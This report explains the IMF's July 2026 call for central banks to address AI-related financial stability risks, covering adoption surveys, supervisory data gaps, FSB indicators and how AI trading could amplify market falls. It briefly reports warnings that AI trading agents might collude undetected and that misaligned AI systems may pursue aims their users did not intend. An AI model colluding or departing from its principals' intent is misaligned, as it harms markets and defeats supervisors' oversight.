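# The IMF's July 2026 call on central banks to prepare for financial risks from AI

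## What did the IMF ask central banks to do in July 2026?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an organisation of 191 countries that monitors the world economy, advises governments and lends to members that run short of foreign currency. On 23 July 2026 it published a blog post by Tobias Adrian, head of its work on monetary and capital markets, about how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect financial stability. *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) gave central banks and financial supervisors three priorities. The first is to strengthen the oversight and governance of AI in trading, lending and their own supervisory work. The second is to get a clearer view of where firms use AI, which suppliers and models those firms depend on, and which trading strategies are likely to move together. The third is to cooperate more closely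 across borders on cyber defence and operational resilience, the ability to keep essential services running or restore them quickly after a disruption.

The post is about the AI that financial firms and public authorities use, not whether investors have paid too much for shares in AI companies. Adrian had made the same distinction three weeks earlier in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026), a speech at the European Central Bank's (ECB's) annual conference in Sintra, Portugal.

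### Central banks, supervisors and kinds of AI

A central bank issues a country's money, sets its main interest rate and usually runs or oversees the systems through which banks pay one another. In a crisis it can lend to banks when nobody else will. A supervisor is the public authority, often part of the central bank, that checks whether financial firms operate safely. Both look after financial stability, which is the financial system's ability to keep making payments, lending and trading when a shock hits.

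Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system as a whole stops working properly. For example, one bank's losses on bad loans hurt its owners, but they harm everyone if other banks stop lending to each other because they cannot tell which bank is next. IMF staff made the same distinction in their October 2026 stability report. As 耿 and 刘 (2026) summarised it for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, a shock need not threaten stability by itself, but becomes systemic when weaknesses in the markets amplify it enough to damage lending and other basic services. Most of the dangers in Adrian's July post, such as traders copying each other, suppliers failing and criminals breaking into banks, existed long before AI, but he argues that AI can make such trouble spread faster and reach more firms at once.

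"AI" here covers several technologies, some newer to finance than others. In machine learning, a computer program learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Lenders have used it for years to score borrowers, and high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, rely on it heavily. Generative AI produces text, code or images, and includes the large language models behind chatbots. It can process company earnings calls and regulatory filings as they come out, help loan officers review information about borrowers, and make it faster to code trading strategies and test them on past prices.

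An AI agent goes further by taking a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. It might grant a loan and then monitor the borrower, or trade in a market alongside other agents. In his Sintra speech, Adrian warned that trading agents may end up colluding, and that authorities could find this hard to detect. He did not mention agents in the July post, where he wrote more loosely of many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information.

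### The recommendations

Some of Adrian's recommendations extend tools that supervisors already have, such as stress tests, which estimate how firms or markets would fare in a severe but plausible scenario. Others concern model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or used incorrectly, and explainability, which is how well people can explain why a model gave a particular output. SupTech is technology, including AI, that supervisors use in their own work. The table lists Adrian's recommendations alongside the existing practice that the post mentions in each area.

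| Area | What central banks and supervisors should do | Existing practice Adrian mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Markets (trading and lending) | Monitor AI-driven strategies more closely. Map which strategies and assets may move together. Make stress tests capture the speed, scale and interaction of AI-based decisions. Gather better data on AI adoption, dependence on particular models and market exposures. Seek more openness about how firms use their key models. Keep strong safeguards around model risk. | None |
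| Infrastructure | Map AI-related dependencies across the whole system. Set minimum resilience standards for key providers. Plan for outages that hit many firms together. Avoid rules that favour a few approved AI providers or push firms towards the same tools. Weigh the benefits of known suppliers against the risks of concentration. | The ECB and the Bank of England have extended their resilience rules to critical outside suppliers, including AI and cloud companies. |
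| Supervision | Use AI to support supervisors' judgment, not to replace it. Require sound governance, explainability and human oversight for SupTech. Invest in supervisors' skills and capacity. Consider help from specialised outside institutions in assessing complex AI systems. | Several authorities have adopted the principle that AI supports judgment. Authorities in France, Portugal, Germany and Japan, among others, already use SupTech. |
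| Cyber | Raise expectations for firms' cyber resilience. Run system-wide exercises that include AI-enabled attacks. Share more information on threats and defences. Invest in defensive AI within clear limits. | Japanese authorities have assessed preparedness with major institutions. The Group of Seven has worked on AI-enabled threats as a shared weakness. |

Nothing on the list would ban a use of AI or make banks hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Adrian expects capital and liquidity buffers to remain central and wants better data alongside them. No item on the list has a deadline, a threshold or a named body to lead the work. That leaves much undecided, especially on cooperation, which is one of the three headline priorities but consists mostly of sharing information.

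Adrian's post gives examples of authorities that had already started work on outside suppliers and on SupTech. It gives none for AI in trading (hence the empty cell in the markets row), so this is probably where the IMF is asking the most of central banks.

### What weight the post carries

The post is not binding. Adrian, its sole author, is a senior member of IMF staff, whereas the IMF's formal decisions belong to its Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries. A longer staff paper from June, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), states that its views do not necessarily represent those of the IMF, its Board or its management. By contrast, the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for system-wide financial dangers, issued a formal institutional warning about frontier AI and cyber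 risk in July. Its General Board had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June, according to *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System*, a notice from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA.

The IMF does not supervise banks in any country, but Adrian said it can promote its recommendations through surveillance, financial-sector assessments and capacity development.

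Surveillance is the IMF's regular monitoring of its members. It includes a review of each country's economy, normally once a year, called an Article IV consultation. The Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) is a deeper examination of a country's banks, markets and supervisors. Lusa's *Portugal* (2026), a news agency report, explains that this examination is mandatory at intervals for countries whose financial systems matter to the rest of the world. When the IMF finished its assessment of Portugal in June 2026, the country's central bank welcomed the recommendations and promised to take them into account in its future work. The IMF can expect little more than such a promise, because countries don't have to follow its advice.

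The IMF does follow up on recommendations from its assessments, though. A week after Adrian's post, the Saudi central bank, SAMA (2026), reported that the IMF's Executive Board had noted the bank's progress on recommendations from a 2024 assessment, including a framework for crisis preparedness. The report is SAMA's own press release and dwells on the praise, but it shows that the Board can revisit a recommendation two years later, which would never happen with one made only in a blog post.

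These reviews could come to cover AI, as they already cover cyber risk. The IMF's assessment *Euro Area* (2025) examines how the ECB supervises cyber risk at large banks and in the payment and settlement systems that the euro area's central banks operate. Adrian and colleagues add that cybersecurity is now part of both the assessments and the IMF's capacity development, meaning training and technical help for officials. Adrian told reporters in April 2026 that the IMF had been helping members with cybersecurity for more than eight years, according to Capacity's *Finance leaders in Washington issue stark warning on AI cyber threats* (2026). At the IMF's annual meetings in October, ten partners pledged over $100 million for capacity development as a whole, not for AI in particular, according to TMTPost's *国际货币基金组织总裁：秋季年会达成三项核心共识* (2026).

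Member governments have given the subject some backing. On 17 April 2026 the IMF (2026) published a statement by the chair of its ministerial committee, who listed stronger surveillance of systemic risks from AI, nonbanks (financial firms such as insurers and hedge funds) and digital assets among the ongoing priorities. The IMF was also conducting a general review of its surveillance in 2026, and the Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* lists AI among the emerging policy areas at issue. It is less certain how bluntly staff will then speak to large members. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has published a proposal to keep country reports from being watered down during internal clearance, which includes regularly surveying staff on whether their messages reach the Board and the public.

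### The IMF's statements in order

Much of what the IMF said about AI and financial stability in 2026 concerned cyberattacks. The July post is broader than several earlier warnings.

- **October 2024.** IMF staff devoted a chapter of the *Global Financial Stability Report*, their twice-yearly survey of financial markets, to AI in capital markets. It is probably the analysis behind Adrian's July remark that some AI-based funds change their holdings much faster than traditional ones.
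- **12 April 2026.** Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, said on American television that the world could not yet protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks. "Time is not our friend on this one," she added, in CBS News' *Full transcript* (2026). Days before, the US Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve had met Wall Street leaders about a new model from the AI company Anthropic.
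- **7 May 2026.** In the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), Adrian and two colleagues urged authorities to treat cybersecurity as a core question of financial stability.
- **30 June 2026.** The IMF published the staff note on AI and cybersecurity by Adrian and colleagues, and on the same day Adrian gave the Sintra speech. AI had come up in just about every conversation at that conference, as Reuters reported in *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026).
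- **23 July 2026.** Adrian's post brought trading, lending, suppliers, SupTech and cyber defence together in one list of requests.
- **13 October 2026.** The new stability report named three main risks, as 耿 and 刘 reported: a fall in the price of AI-related assets, a sharp rise in government borrowing costs, and cyber threats.
- **15 October 2026.** Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, called for resilience testing of banks and wrote that existing tools, such as capital requirements, can contain the build-up of risk.
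- **3 December 2026.** At a conference that the IMF held with China's central bank, Georgieva listed herding by AI agents among the risks. Herding means that many traders buy or sell the same things at the same time. She asked central banks to invest faster in cyber defence and to build fuller, more timely supervisory data, as 葛 reported in *IMF总裁：AI狂飙时代，货币政策与金融防线如何重塑？* (2026).

Georgieva has come closest to Adrian's July list in her December speech. She also moved a little from her October position by asking whether existing tools are strong enough, and reach far enough, for the speed and scale of the change. The July post had already covered better data and AI-driven herding, so at least part of a staff member's argument has since appeared in a speech by the head of the organisation.

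### The tone of the post and its reception

Adrian called AI's effect on trading and investment so far "evolutionary rather than disruptive", but noted that large investment banks, asset managers and hedge funds are integrating it at a growing pace. He judged the effects largely positive in normal markets. AI can make assets easier to trade, lower the cost of each trade and help prices reflect news sooner, and it helps lenders catch fraud and use more data about consumers and small businesses. When markets are under stress, however, the same speed can amplify a fall in prices. Adrian allowed that well-governed AI with good safeguards might in time offset human biases and make decisions more varied, rather than encouraging herding.

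Adrian had been just as careful before the post. In an interview on 1 July, he warned against rules that are based only on the downside and stifle productivity gains, according to Pinol's *Policymakers Must Not Stifle AI*, written for the financial news service MNI. Georgieva was gloomier on 16 October, though she was speaking of AI in general rather than its use in finance, which was Adrian's subject. She said that the risks of AI may exceed its opportunities without adequate safeguards and an ethical framework, according to AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026).

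The July post seems to have drawn much less attention than the one in May, which reached the general press within a day, for example in Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026). A frightening new model was in the news that spring, and a list of supervisory tasks is less newsworthy. In the specialist press, Central Banking's *Central banks’ AI policies must ‘catch up’ with times* presented the July post as a warning that central banks' AI policies are lagging. That reading is fair but somewhat broad, because Adrian's line about catching up is in the passage on trading and lending, just after the point that even sophisticated firms can struggle to explain what an AI-based strategy did under stress. He was more positive about work on outside suppliers and SupTech, which he said several authorities had begun.

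## How much do banks, insurers and investment firms use AI, and can authorities see it?

About four in five financial firms that answer surveys use AI in some form, but very few let it act without close human control. Authorities know less about which of these systems are essential to a firm, and they know least about AI in trading. In July, Adrian asked for data on adoption, models and market exposures, which would help close that gap, but he did not specify who should report what, or how often.

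### Adoption by kind of firm and by task

The widest recent survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Its researchers surveyed 352 financial firms, as well as AI suppliers and public authorities, between October 2025 and January 2026. The IMF advised on the method and helped distribute the survey, but had no access to the raw answers. The survey found that 81% of the firms were adopting AI, meaning they were at least running a pilot. Half of those were still at the pilot stage, and only 14% of all firms said AI was transforming their organisation. Adoption was higher among fintechs (financial companies built around technology) than among traditional institutions, at 87% compared with 74%.

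These shares are probably too high for the financial sector as a whole. Firms took part voluntarily, often after an invitation from a partner organisation or on LinkedIn, and firms keen on AI had more reason to reply. The sample also leans towards small companies, as 37% of the firms had fewer than about 50 employees and only 19 firms had more than 50,000. This matters for financial stability because one giant bank's failure could do far more damage than the failure of a hundred start-ups.

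Official figures are most detailed for the UK, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets, have run four surveys. The latest, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), was published on 26 October and put adoption at 86%, according to *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026). The share was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The 2026 survey was open to all firms until 31 July, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026), but only about 100 completed it. With so few responses, chance alone could move a share like 86% by about seven percentage points either way, even in a random sample. I wouldn't read much into the exact size of the latest rise, though the growth since 2022 is too large to be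 due to chance.

Figures by kind of firm are harder to find, and they don't always agree. Tech Monitor reported that 95% of insurers used AI in the 2024 UK survey, which 118 firms answered. But in the US, insurers and lenders used AI less often than securities and investment firms in 2025, according to a Census Bureau survey in which businesses report every two weeks whether they use AI to produce goods or services. The survey includes many small firms, so its results can obscure what large insurers do, and an insurer that uses AI only in its back office might well answer no.

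Evidence on investment funds and market infrastructure is mostly descriptive. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, has counted how often AI terms appear in funds' regulatory and marketing documents, which shows what funds tell investors but not how they trade. The hedge fund firms Citadel and Bridgewater reportedly use AI but don't let it make trading decisions on its own. Adrian says that exchanges, payment systems and clearing houses (which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades) use AI to monitor activity and spot anomalies, but doesn't say what share of each does so.

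The table shows how many firms in the Cambridge survey had fully deployed AI for each of ten common tasks, and how many were still piloting or developing it.

| Task | Fully deployed | Pilot or development |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | 42% | 33% |
| Process automation | 32% | 47% |
| Managing data and internal knowledge | 30% | 39% |
| Fraud detection | 29% | 28% |
| Customer support | 27% | 46% |
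| Credit risk and underwriting | 26% | 28% |
| Money-laundering and identity checks | 24% | 28% |
| Investment research and ideas | 18% | 34% |
| Market risk | 12% | 27% |
| Trading and portfolio intelligence | 8% | 24% |

Trading, the use that worries Adrian most, ranks lowest, but its share depends a lot on which firms are counted. The 106 firms that used AI for trading and portfolio intelligence make up 32% of nearly the whole sample. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance compares fintechs with traditional institutions, the same 106 firms, split between the two groups, make up 40% of one and 42% of the other. These shares are probably higher because the comparison leaves out firms that do no trading. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a supervisor of trading firms.

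### From summarising documents to acting alone

The surveys define AI broadly. The Cambridge report's category of classical machine learning includes logistic regression, a long-established statistical method that can estimate a borrower's probability of default from their income and payment history. A lender could therefore count as an AI user without having changed its method in decades. The UK surveys also cover both machine learning and newer kinds of AI, so the 86% figure doesn't measure how many firms have adopted chatbots or agents since 2022.

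It matters more what firms let the technology do. A bad summary of a document may cost an analyst some time, while a bad credit score can turn away a good borrower or let in a poor one. A program that trades alone can lose money before anyone notices. None of the surveys divides firms neatly along these lines, but the task figures give a rough idea:

- **Helping staff with documents, data and routine work.** 79% of firms in the Cambridge survey were at least piloting process automation, and 69% were doing so for data and knowledge management.
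- **Feeding a decision.** The shares were 57% for fraud detection, 54% for credit risk and 52% for investment research. In each case fewer than a third of firms had fully deployed the system.
- **Acting alone.** 80% of firms in the 2026 UK survey had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within the following year.

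The UK figures on agents come from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays a Financial Times story. In a survey of about 100 firms, 2% is only one or two firms, which is too few to show which kinds of firm are handing over control. A policy change at one large bank would matter more than the percentage.

The categories above also overlap. A fraud filter can block a card payment before any employee sees it, so a system that "detects" fraud may also be making the decision. Trading is even harder to classify. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, like the two hedge fund firms, do not allow AI to decide trades on its own. This presumably refers to agents and generative AI, because high-frequency programs that use machine learning have long placed orders faster than any person could approve them. A low share for autonomous agents therefore doesn't mean that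 people approve nearly every trade.

Even the number of firms with agents is uncertain. In the Cambridge survey, 52% of firms were at least piloting agents, but only 23% had moved beyond a pilot. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also cites a survey by the chip company NVIDIA, in which 21% of financial institutions had agents in production. The UK's 80% is more recent, and firms may have adopted agents quickly in the months between. A firm could also call one small assistant a "deployed agent", so I suspect part of the gap comes from differing definitions.

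### What authorities cannot see

In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, asked its members how they monitor AI. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The FSB published the results in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), which South Africa's G20 presidency had requested. A large majority of the authorities collected data on adoption, mostly through surveys. Fewer than half did so every year and none more often, which is slow for a technology that changes every few months. Some used the definition of AI in EU law or the similar one from the OECD, others had their own, and a few had none.

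Financial firms outside a regulator's reach are the most obvious gap. The UK surveys cover only firms that the Bank of England or the FCA regulates, so they can miss a foreign hedge fund whose trades move British markets. AI suppliers are also usually outside financial supervision. British authorities planned to hold market-intelligence conversations beyond regulated firms in 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI* (2026). These conversations can help authorities learn about new practices, but they can't establish how many firms use each type of AI.

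AI inside bought software is harder to spot because the firm may know little about it. Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems UK firms consider most important. Only 24% of firms said they knew their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46% of firms already said they only partly understood the AI they used. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* attributed this mainly to models from outside suppliers.

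Firms also report AI models inconsistently. The Financial Stability Board found that when banks buy a model and adapt it, some report it as a third-party model and others as their own. Two surveys could therefore show different levels of dependence on suppliers even if nothing had changed at the firms.

Surveys don't capture unregistered use of AI by staff. An analyst who pastes a confidential loan file into a public chatbot is using AI in credit assessment, but the bank's list of AI systems won't include it, and the manager who fills in the questionnaire may not know. Authorities might learn of such use only after a leak. The Financial Stability Board suggests counting leaks of sensitive data to outside AI tools as a type of cyber incident, which would capture only the leaks that firms discover. It doesn't estimate how common unregistered use is.

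Even with better reporting, authorities would need staff who can interpret it. In the Cambridge survey, 68% of authorities named limited expertise among their own staff as their top constraint in overseeing AI.

### The indicators that the Financial Stability Board proposed

The Financial Stability Board published its list of possible indicators in October 2025, nine months before Adrian's post. It distinguishes direct indicators, which measure a weakness itself, from proxies, which give only indirect clues. National authorities can choose from the list but don't have to use it. The report doesn't estimate how much money or working time the indicators would require, so the last column below shows where the data would come from as a rough guide to the burden.

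| Area | Main indicators | What they would measure | Source and likely burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Inventories of AI uses by activity, type of AI and importance. Share of firms using AI, by task, model and size of firm. Proxies such as patents, job advertisements and technology spending. | How deeply firms rely on AI, and for what | Detailed inventories take firms real work. The proxies mostly use public data and add little or no burden. |
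| Outside suppliers | Share of AI applications that come from third parties. Registers of critical AI services. Number of critical services that rest on one supplier or on closely connected ones. Cost and performance of rival services. | How many firms one failure would hit, and how easily they could switch | Mostly firms, though authorities can add questions to existing reports on suppliers. Prices and performance are largely public. |
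| Markets moving together | Number of firms using the same pre-trained models or training data. Statistical links between AI use and price swings. Degree of autonomy in key markets. | Whether firms are likely to trade alike | Firms would have to describe sensitive strategies. Researchers could do much of the statistical work. |
| Cyber | AI-related attacks, internal incidents and incidents at suppliers. Registers of AI used in defence. | Threats, weak points and defences | Firms could mark AI-related cases in the incident reports that many already file. |
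| Models and governance | Share of AI models in firms' model inventories. Trends in supervisors' findings. Degree of automated decision-making. | How much model risk comes from AI, and how well firms manage it | Firms for the inventories. Supervisors can count their own findings. |
| Fraud and disinformation | Fraud cases involving generative AI. False AI-made news that affects markets. Customer complaints. | Harm from outsiders who use AI | Firms' fraud and complaint records, plus monitoring of news and social media |

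All the indicators in the markets row are proxies. Authorities have no direct measure of how AI models interact, and only a few had tried to collect any data on this. If thirty banks use the same language model to rank bonds for their traders, it might lead them to sell the same bonds on the same day, but using it to draft emails would not. An authority therefore needs to know what each bank uses the model for and, ideally, what assets the bank holds. Adrian's request for data on market exposures is useful for this, although he did not explain how to connect those exposures with the use of a particular model.

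The list also lacks specific indicators for misaligned AI systems, whose aims or decisions depart from what their developers or users intended. The Financial Stability Board had earlier warned about these systems but found such indicators hard to identify. It could only suggest looking at firms' model inventories and risk management.

The IMF's statistics department is also developing ways to choose the most relevant variables and build indicators of AI's effect on the economy, Miguel Segoviano of the IMF writes in a note in the Cambridge report. The department might use the Cambridge data to measure adoption and the gap between fintechs and traditional institutions. Segoviano's main reservation is that the data cover too short a time. The project concerns the wider economy more than financial stability, so it will not by itself supply the data on models and exposures that Adrian wants.

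### Costs and objections

Reporting burdens authorities as well as firms, because authorities often have to ask firms to clarify their answers. Firms are also reluctant to give details in public settings, and those that gain an advantage from AI have the most reason to withhold them. A voluntary survey may therefore miss the strategies that supervisors most want to understand.

The industry's public objections are mostly to new rules in general, not to any one indicator. In late 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, met smaller banks, large international banks and insurers. The firms saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules, Crowdfund Insider reported. In July 2026 the Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks and other capital-market firms, responded to a different FSB consultation, on sound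 practices for adopting AI. Its response was generally supportive, but stressed that firms should be able to build on their existing controls and asked international bodies to avoid conflicting rules, according to its newsletter, GFMA (2026).

The authorities that the Financial Stability Board interviewed prefer rules that apply to any technology, and plan to rely on existing rules unless AI-specific ones become necessary. In July 2026, David Bailey, who is in charge of prudential policy at the Bank of England, described the Bank's approach as "open, flexible and technology-agnostic", according to the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA).

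Authorities told the FSB that they could keep costs down by cutting surveys to a few valuable questions, sharing data with one another and adding questions on AI to reports that firms already file. One authority got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey, which it attributed to the form being easy for firms with little to report.

I think this is a reasonable compromise for suppliers and cyber incidents, where existing reports need only a few more fields. It works less well for trading. Authorities told the Financial Stability Board that AI-specific weaknesses are hard to pick out of broad, technology-neutral reports, and a short questionnaire can't show how two firms' models would react to the same news. To learn that, authorities would have to work more closely with fewer firms, starting with those whose trades are large enough to move prices.

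## How could AI-driven trading make a market fall worse?

AI could deepen a market fall if many trading programs sell the same assets at once, faster than buyers arrive. This has happened without modern AI, most clearly in August 2007 and on 6 May 2010. The worry is that AI will make traders act more alike and make sell-offs happen faster.

Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June 2026 that AI trading agents could amplify price swings if they react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that such agents could also threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month the committee looked at agents in different firms responding to similar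 information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

### From a first shock to forced sales

Suppose a bank reports unexpected losses. Hundreds of trading programs read the announcement within seconds, and most classify it as bad for bank shares and send orders to sell.

How far the price then falls depends on liquidity, which is how easily people can trade an asset without moving its price. Suppose buyers have standing orders for 10,000 of the bank's shares at $100, another 10,000 at $99, and so on down. Sales of 30,000 shares use up the first three orders, and the last trade takes place at $98. If the buyers get nervous and halve their orders, the same sales push the price to $95, a fall more than twice as large on the same news.

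The fall then forces some funds with borrowed money to sell shares. For example, a fund with $10 million of its own money and $40 million of loans might hold $50 million of shares, the most its lender allows at five times the fund's own money. A 2% fall costs it $1 million, which leaves $9 million of its own money and $49 million of shares. The limit is now $45 million, so the fund has to sell $4 million of shares, about 8% of its holdings, even if its managers think prices will recover. A fund with no spare cash also has to sell if it gets a margin call, a lender's demand for more cash or collateral. These sales lower prices again, and other funds reach their own limits.

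Firms that could keep their assets also have a reason to sell. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) describes how each firm hit by a shock chooses to "run or stay". Staying is right if the trouble passes. If it doesn't, the first to sell get the best prices and the last may go bankrupt, so a firm that expects others to run should run before them. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, its banks were left to sell the shares behind its bets. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture chapter by Danielsson (2026). The incentive to run first existed before AI, but a program can act on it faster than a committee of bankers can.

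### Three reasons why traders act alike

Traders may sell at the same time because they use the same data, use the same or similar models, or face the same risk limits. The cause matters because a remedy for one may not address the others.

Shared data can mislead even very different models. If a false report of a bank failure reaches every news feed, a simple statistical program and a large language model may both sell. A few vendors, such as Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P Global, supply much of the industry's data and analysis, and Danielsson and Uthemann fear that the vendors' customers will see the same risks and opportunities. Prices are also shared data. One program's sales lower the price, and other programs treat the lower price as new information, so they can end up acting together without communicating.

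Similar models can produce similar orders even from different data, because they may weigh a profit warning or a rise in interest rates in the same way. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, describes correlated signals from similar language models as a plausible cause of simultaneous sales, but not one that researchers have observed in real markets. Danielsson expects most firms to end up using the same few models. He doubts that freely downloadable models would help much, because their developers train them on largely the same data.

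Risk limits can force even traders with different strategies to sell. Two funds that use different models and data will both sell if their lenders demand cash at the same time. They may also sell assets unrelated to the original loss because those are the easiest to sell. The risk that the funds will sell together is hard to detect in advance, since their trades may look unrelated until both start losing money.

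### Two rough calculations

The first calculation shows how much a little similarity matters. Suppose that N traders each place an order, which may be to buy or to sell. Each order averages zero and has standard deviation s, a measure of its typical size. Each pair of orders has correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of the total, which is its standard deviation squared, is Ns² from the individual orders plus N(N−1)rs² from the pairs. Taking the square root gives:

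standard deviation of the total = s × √(N(1 + (N−1)r))

For 100 traders, the typical imbalance that the rest of the market has to absorb is 10s if their orders are unrelated, about 33s at a correlation of 0.1 and about 71s at 0.5. A correlation of 0.1 therefore more than triples the imbalance, yet a supervisor who compared only two of these traders would hardly notice it. Adding more traders doesn't solve the problem. With 1,000 traders, the imbalance is about 32s if their orders are unrelated, because most of them cancel out, but about 318s at a correlation of 0.1.

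The second calculation covers the feedback from forced sales. If each 1% fall triggers sales that push prices down by a further k%, a first fall of d leads to another of kd, then k²d, and so on. For k below 1, the total is:

d + kd + k²d + … = d/(1−k)

The fall doubles at k = 0.5 and grows fivefold at k = 0.8. The table applies this to a first fall of 2%.

| k | Total fall | Rounds of further sales before nine-tenths of the fall has happened |
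|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 21 |

A small increase in k deepens the fall most when k is already high. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total fall, whereas going from 0.2 to 0.3 adds less than half a percentage point. At k = 1 or above, the sum grows without limit, so only something outside the calculation could stop the fall.

The formula doesn't include speed, but speed matters because the fall happens over many rounds. At k = 0.8, ten rounds take two working weeks if each one waits for the next day's margin calls, but only five minutes if each lasts 30 seconds. An investor with cash has time to study the prices and buy within two weeks, but probably not within five minutes.

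Such buyers are the most important omission from both calculations. Suppose k is 0.8 and bargain hunters lift prices by 0.3% for every 1% fall. The net k is then 0.5, and the first fall doubles instead of growing fivefold. The calculations also treat r and k as fixed. In a real crisis, r can jump when many funds hit their limits together, and k can rise as buyers withdraw, or fall once the weakest funds have nothing left to sell. Traders differ greatly in size, so one huge fund could matter more than 99 small ones. The first formula also measures only the size of the imbalance, which could equally be a rush to buy.

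### August 2007: three days of losses for quantitative funds

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful American hedge funds lost record amounts. The heavy losses began over two days when the overall stock market was calm. These "quant" funds used computer models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to bet against, in roughly equal dollar amounts, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly have affected them.

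The funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, reconstructed the week with a simple test strategy. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. It lost 1.16% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, then fell almost 3% on Thursday.

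Borrowing would have made those losses much larger. If a fund following the strategy had held positions worth eight times its own money, counting both purchases and bets against shares, it would have lost just over a quarter of that money by Thursday evening. It would have gained almost 24% on Friday, but only if it had kept its positions, and many funds had cut theirs. Press reports put real funds' losses for the month at between 5% and 30% by the following week.

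Khandani and Lo think one or more large funds sold their shares quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. This pushed down the shares that similar funds owned and pushed up those they had bet against. Those funds lost money and cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same direction.

All three causes of similar behaviour probably played a part. The funds had searched the same historical data and found the same patterns, many used the same commercial risk models, and they cut their positions in response to the same kinds of losses and lenders' limits. Liquidity also shrank. A follow-up study of individual trades, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008), found signs that firms which normally stand ready to buy and sell had withdrawn money starting on 8 August.

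Crowding and debt had made the funds more fragile. The test strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, had dropped from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 as funds put more money into trading the same patterns. To earn as much in 2007 as in 1998, a fund would have needed positions worth almost nine times its own money. By contrast, the strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia's default set off a crisis in bond markets.

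The evidence is indirect, and both papers call their explanation tentative, but Friday's rebound supports it. If investors had learned something bad about the companies themselves, there would have been no reason for prices to recover so quickly. Either the forced sellers had finished or new buyers had spotted bargains, or both.

### 6 May 2010: a crash and recovery in 36 minutes

A flash crash is a very fast fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours. The best-known one started in the E-mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on the S&P 500 or protect themselves against a fall. The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and then rose 6.4% in the next 23, according to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), which used confidential records of every trade.

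Prices were already volatile that afternoon when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. According to American regulators' official report, quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues, the program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This created another feedback loop, because the program sold more when trading was heavier, and volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times higher than earlier in the day.

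Much of that volume did nothing to absorb the sales. The 16 most active high-frequency accounts rarely held more than 4,000 contracts between them, so they had to resell what they bought. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 2:45:28, standing buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, worth less than $60 million and under 1% of that morning's level. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

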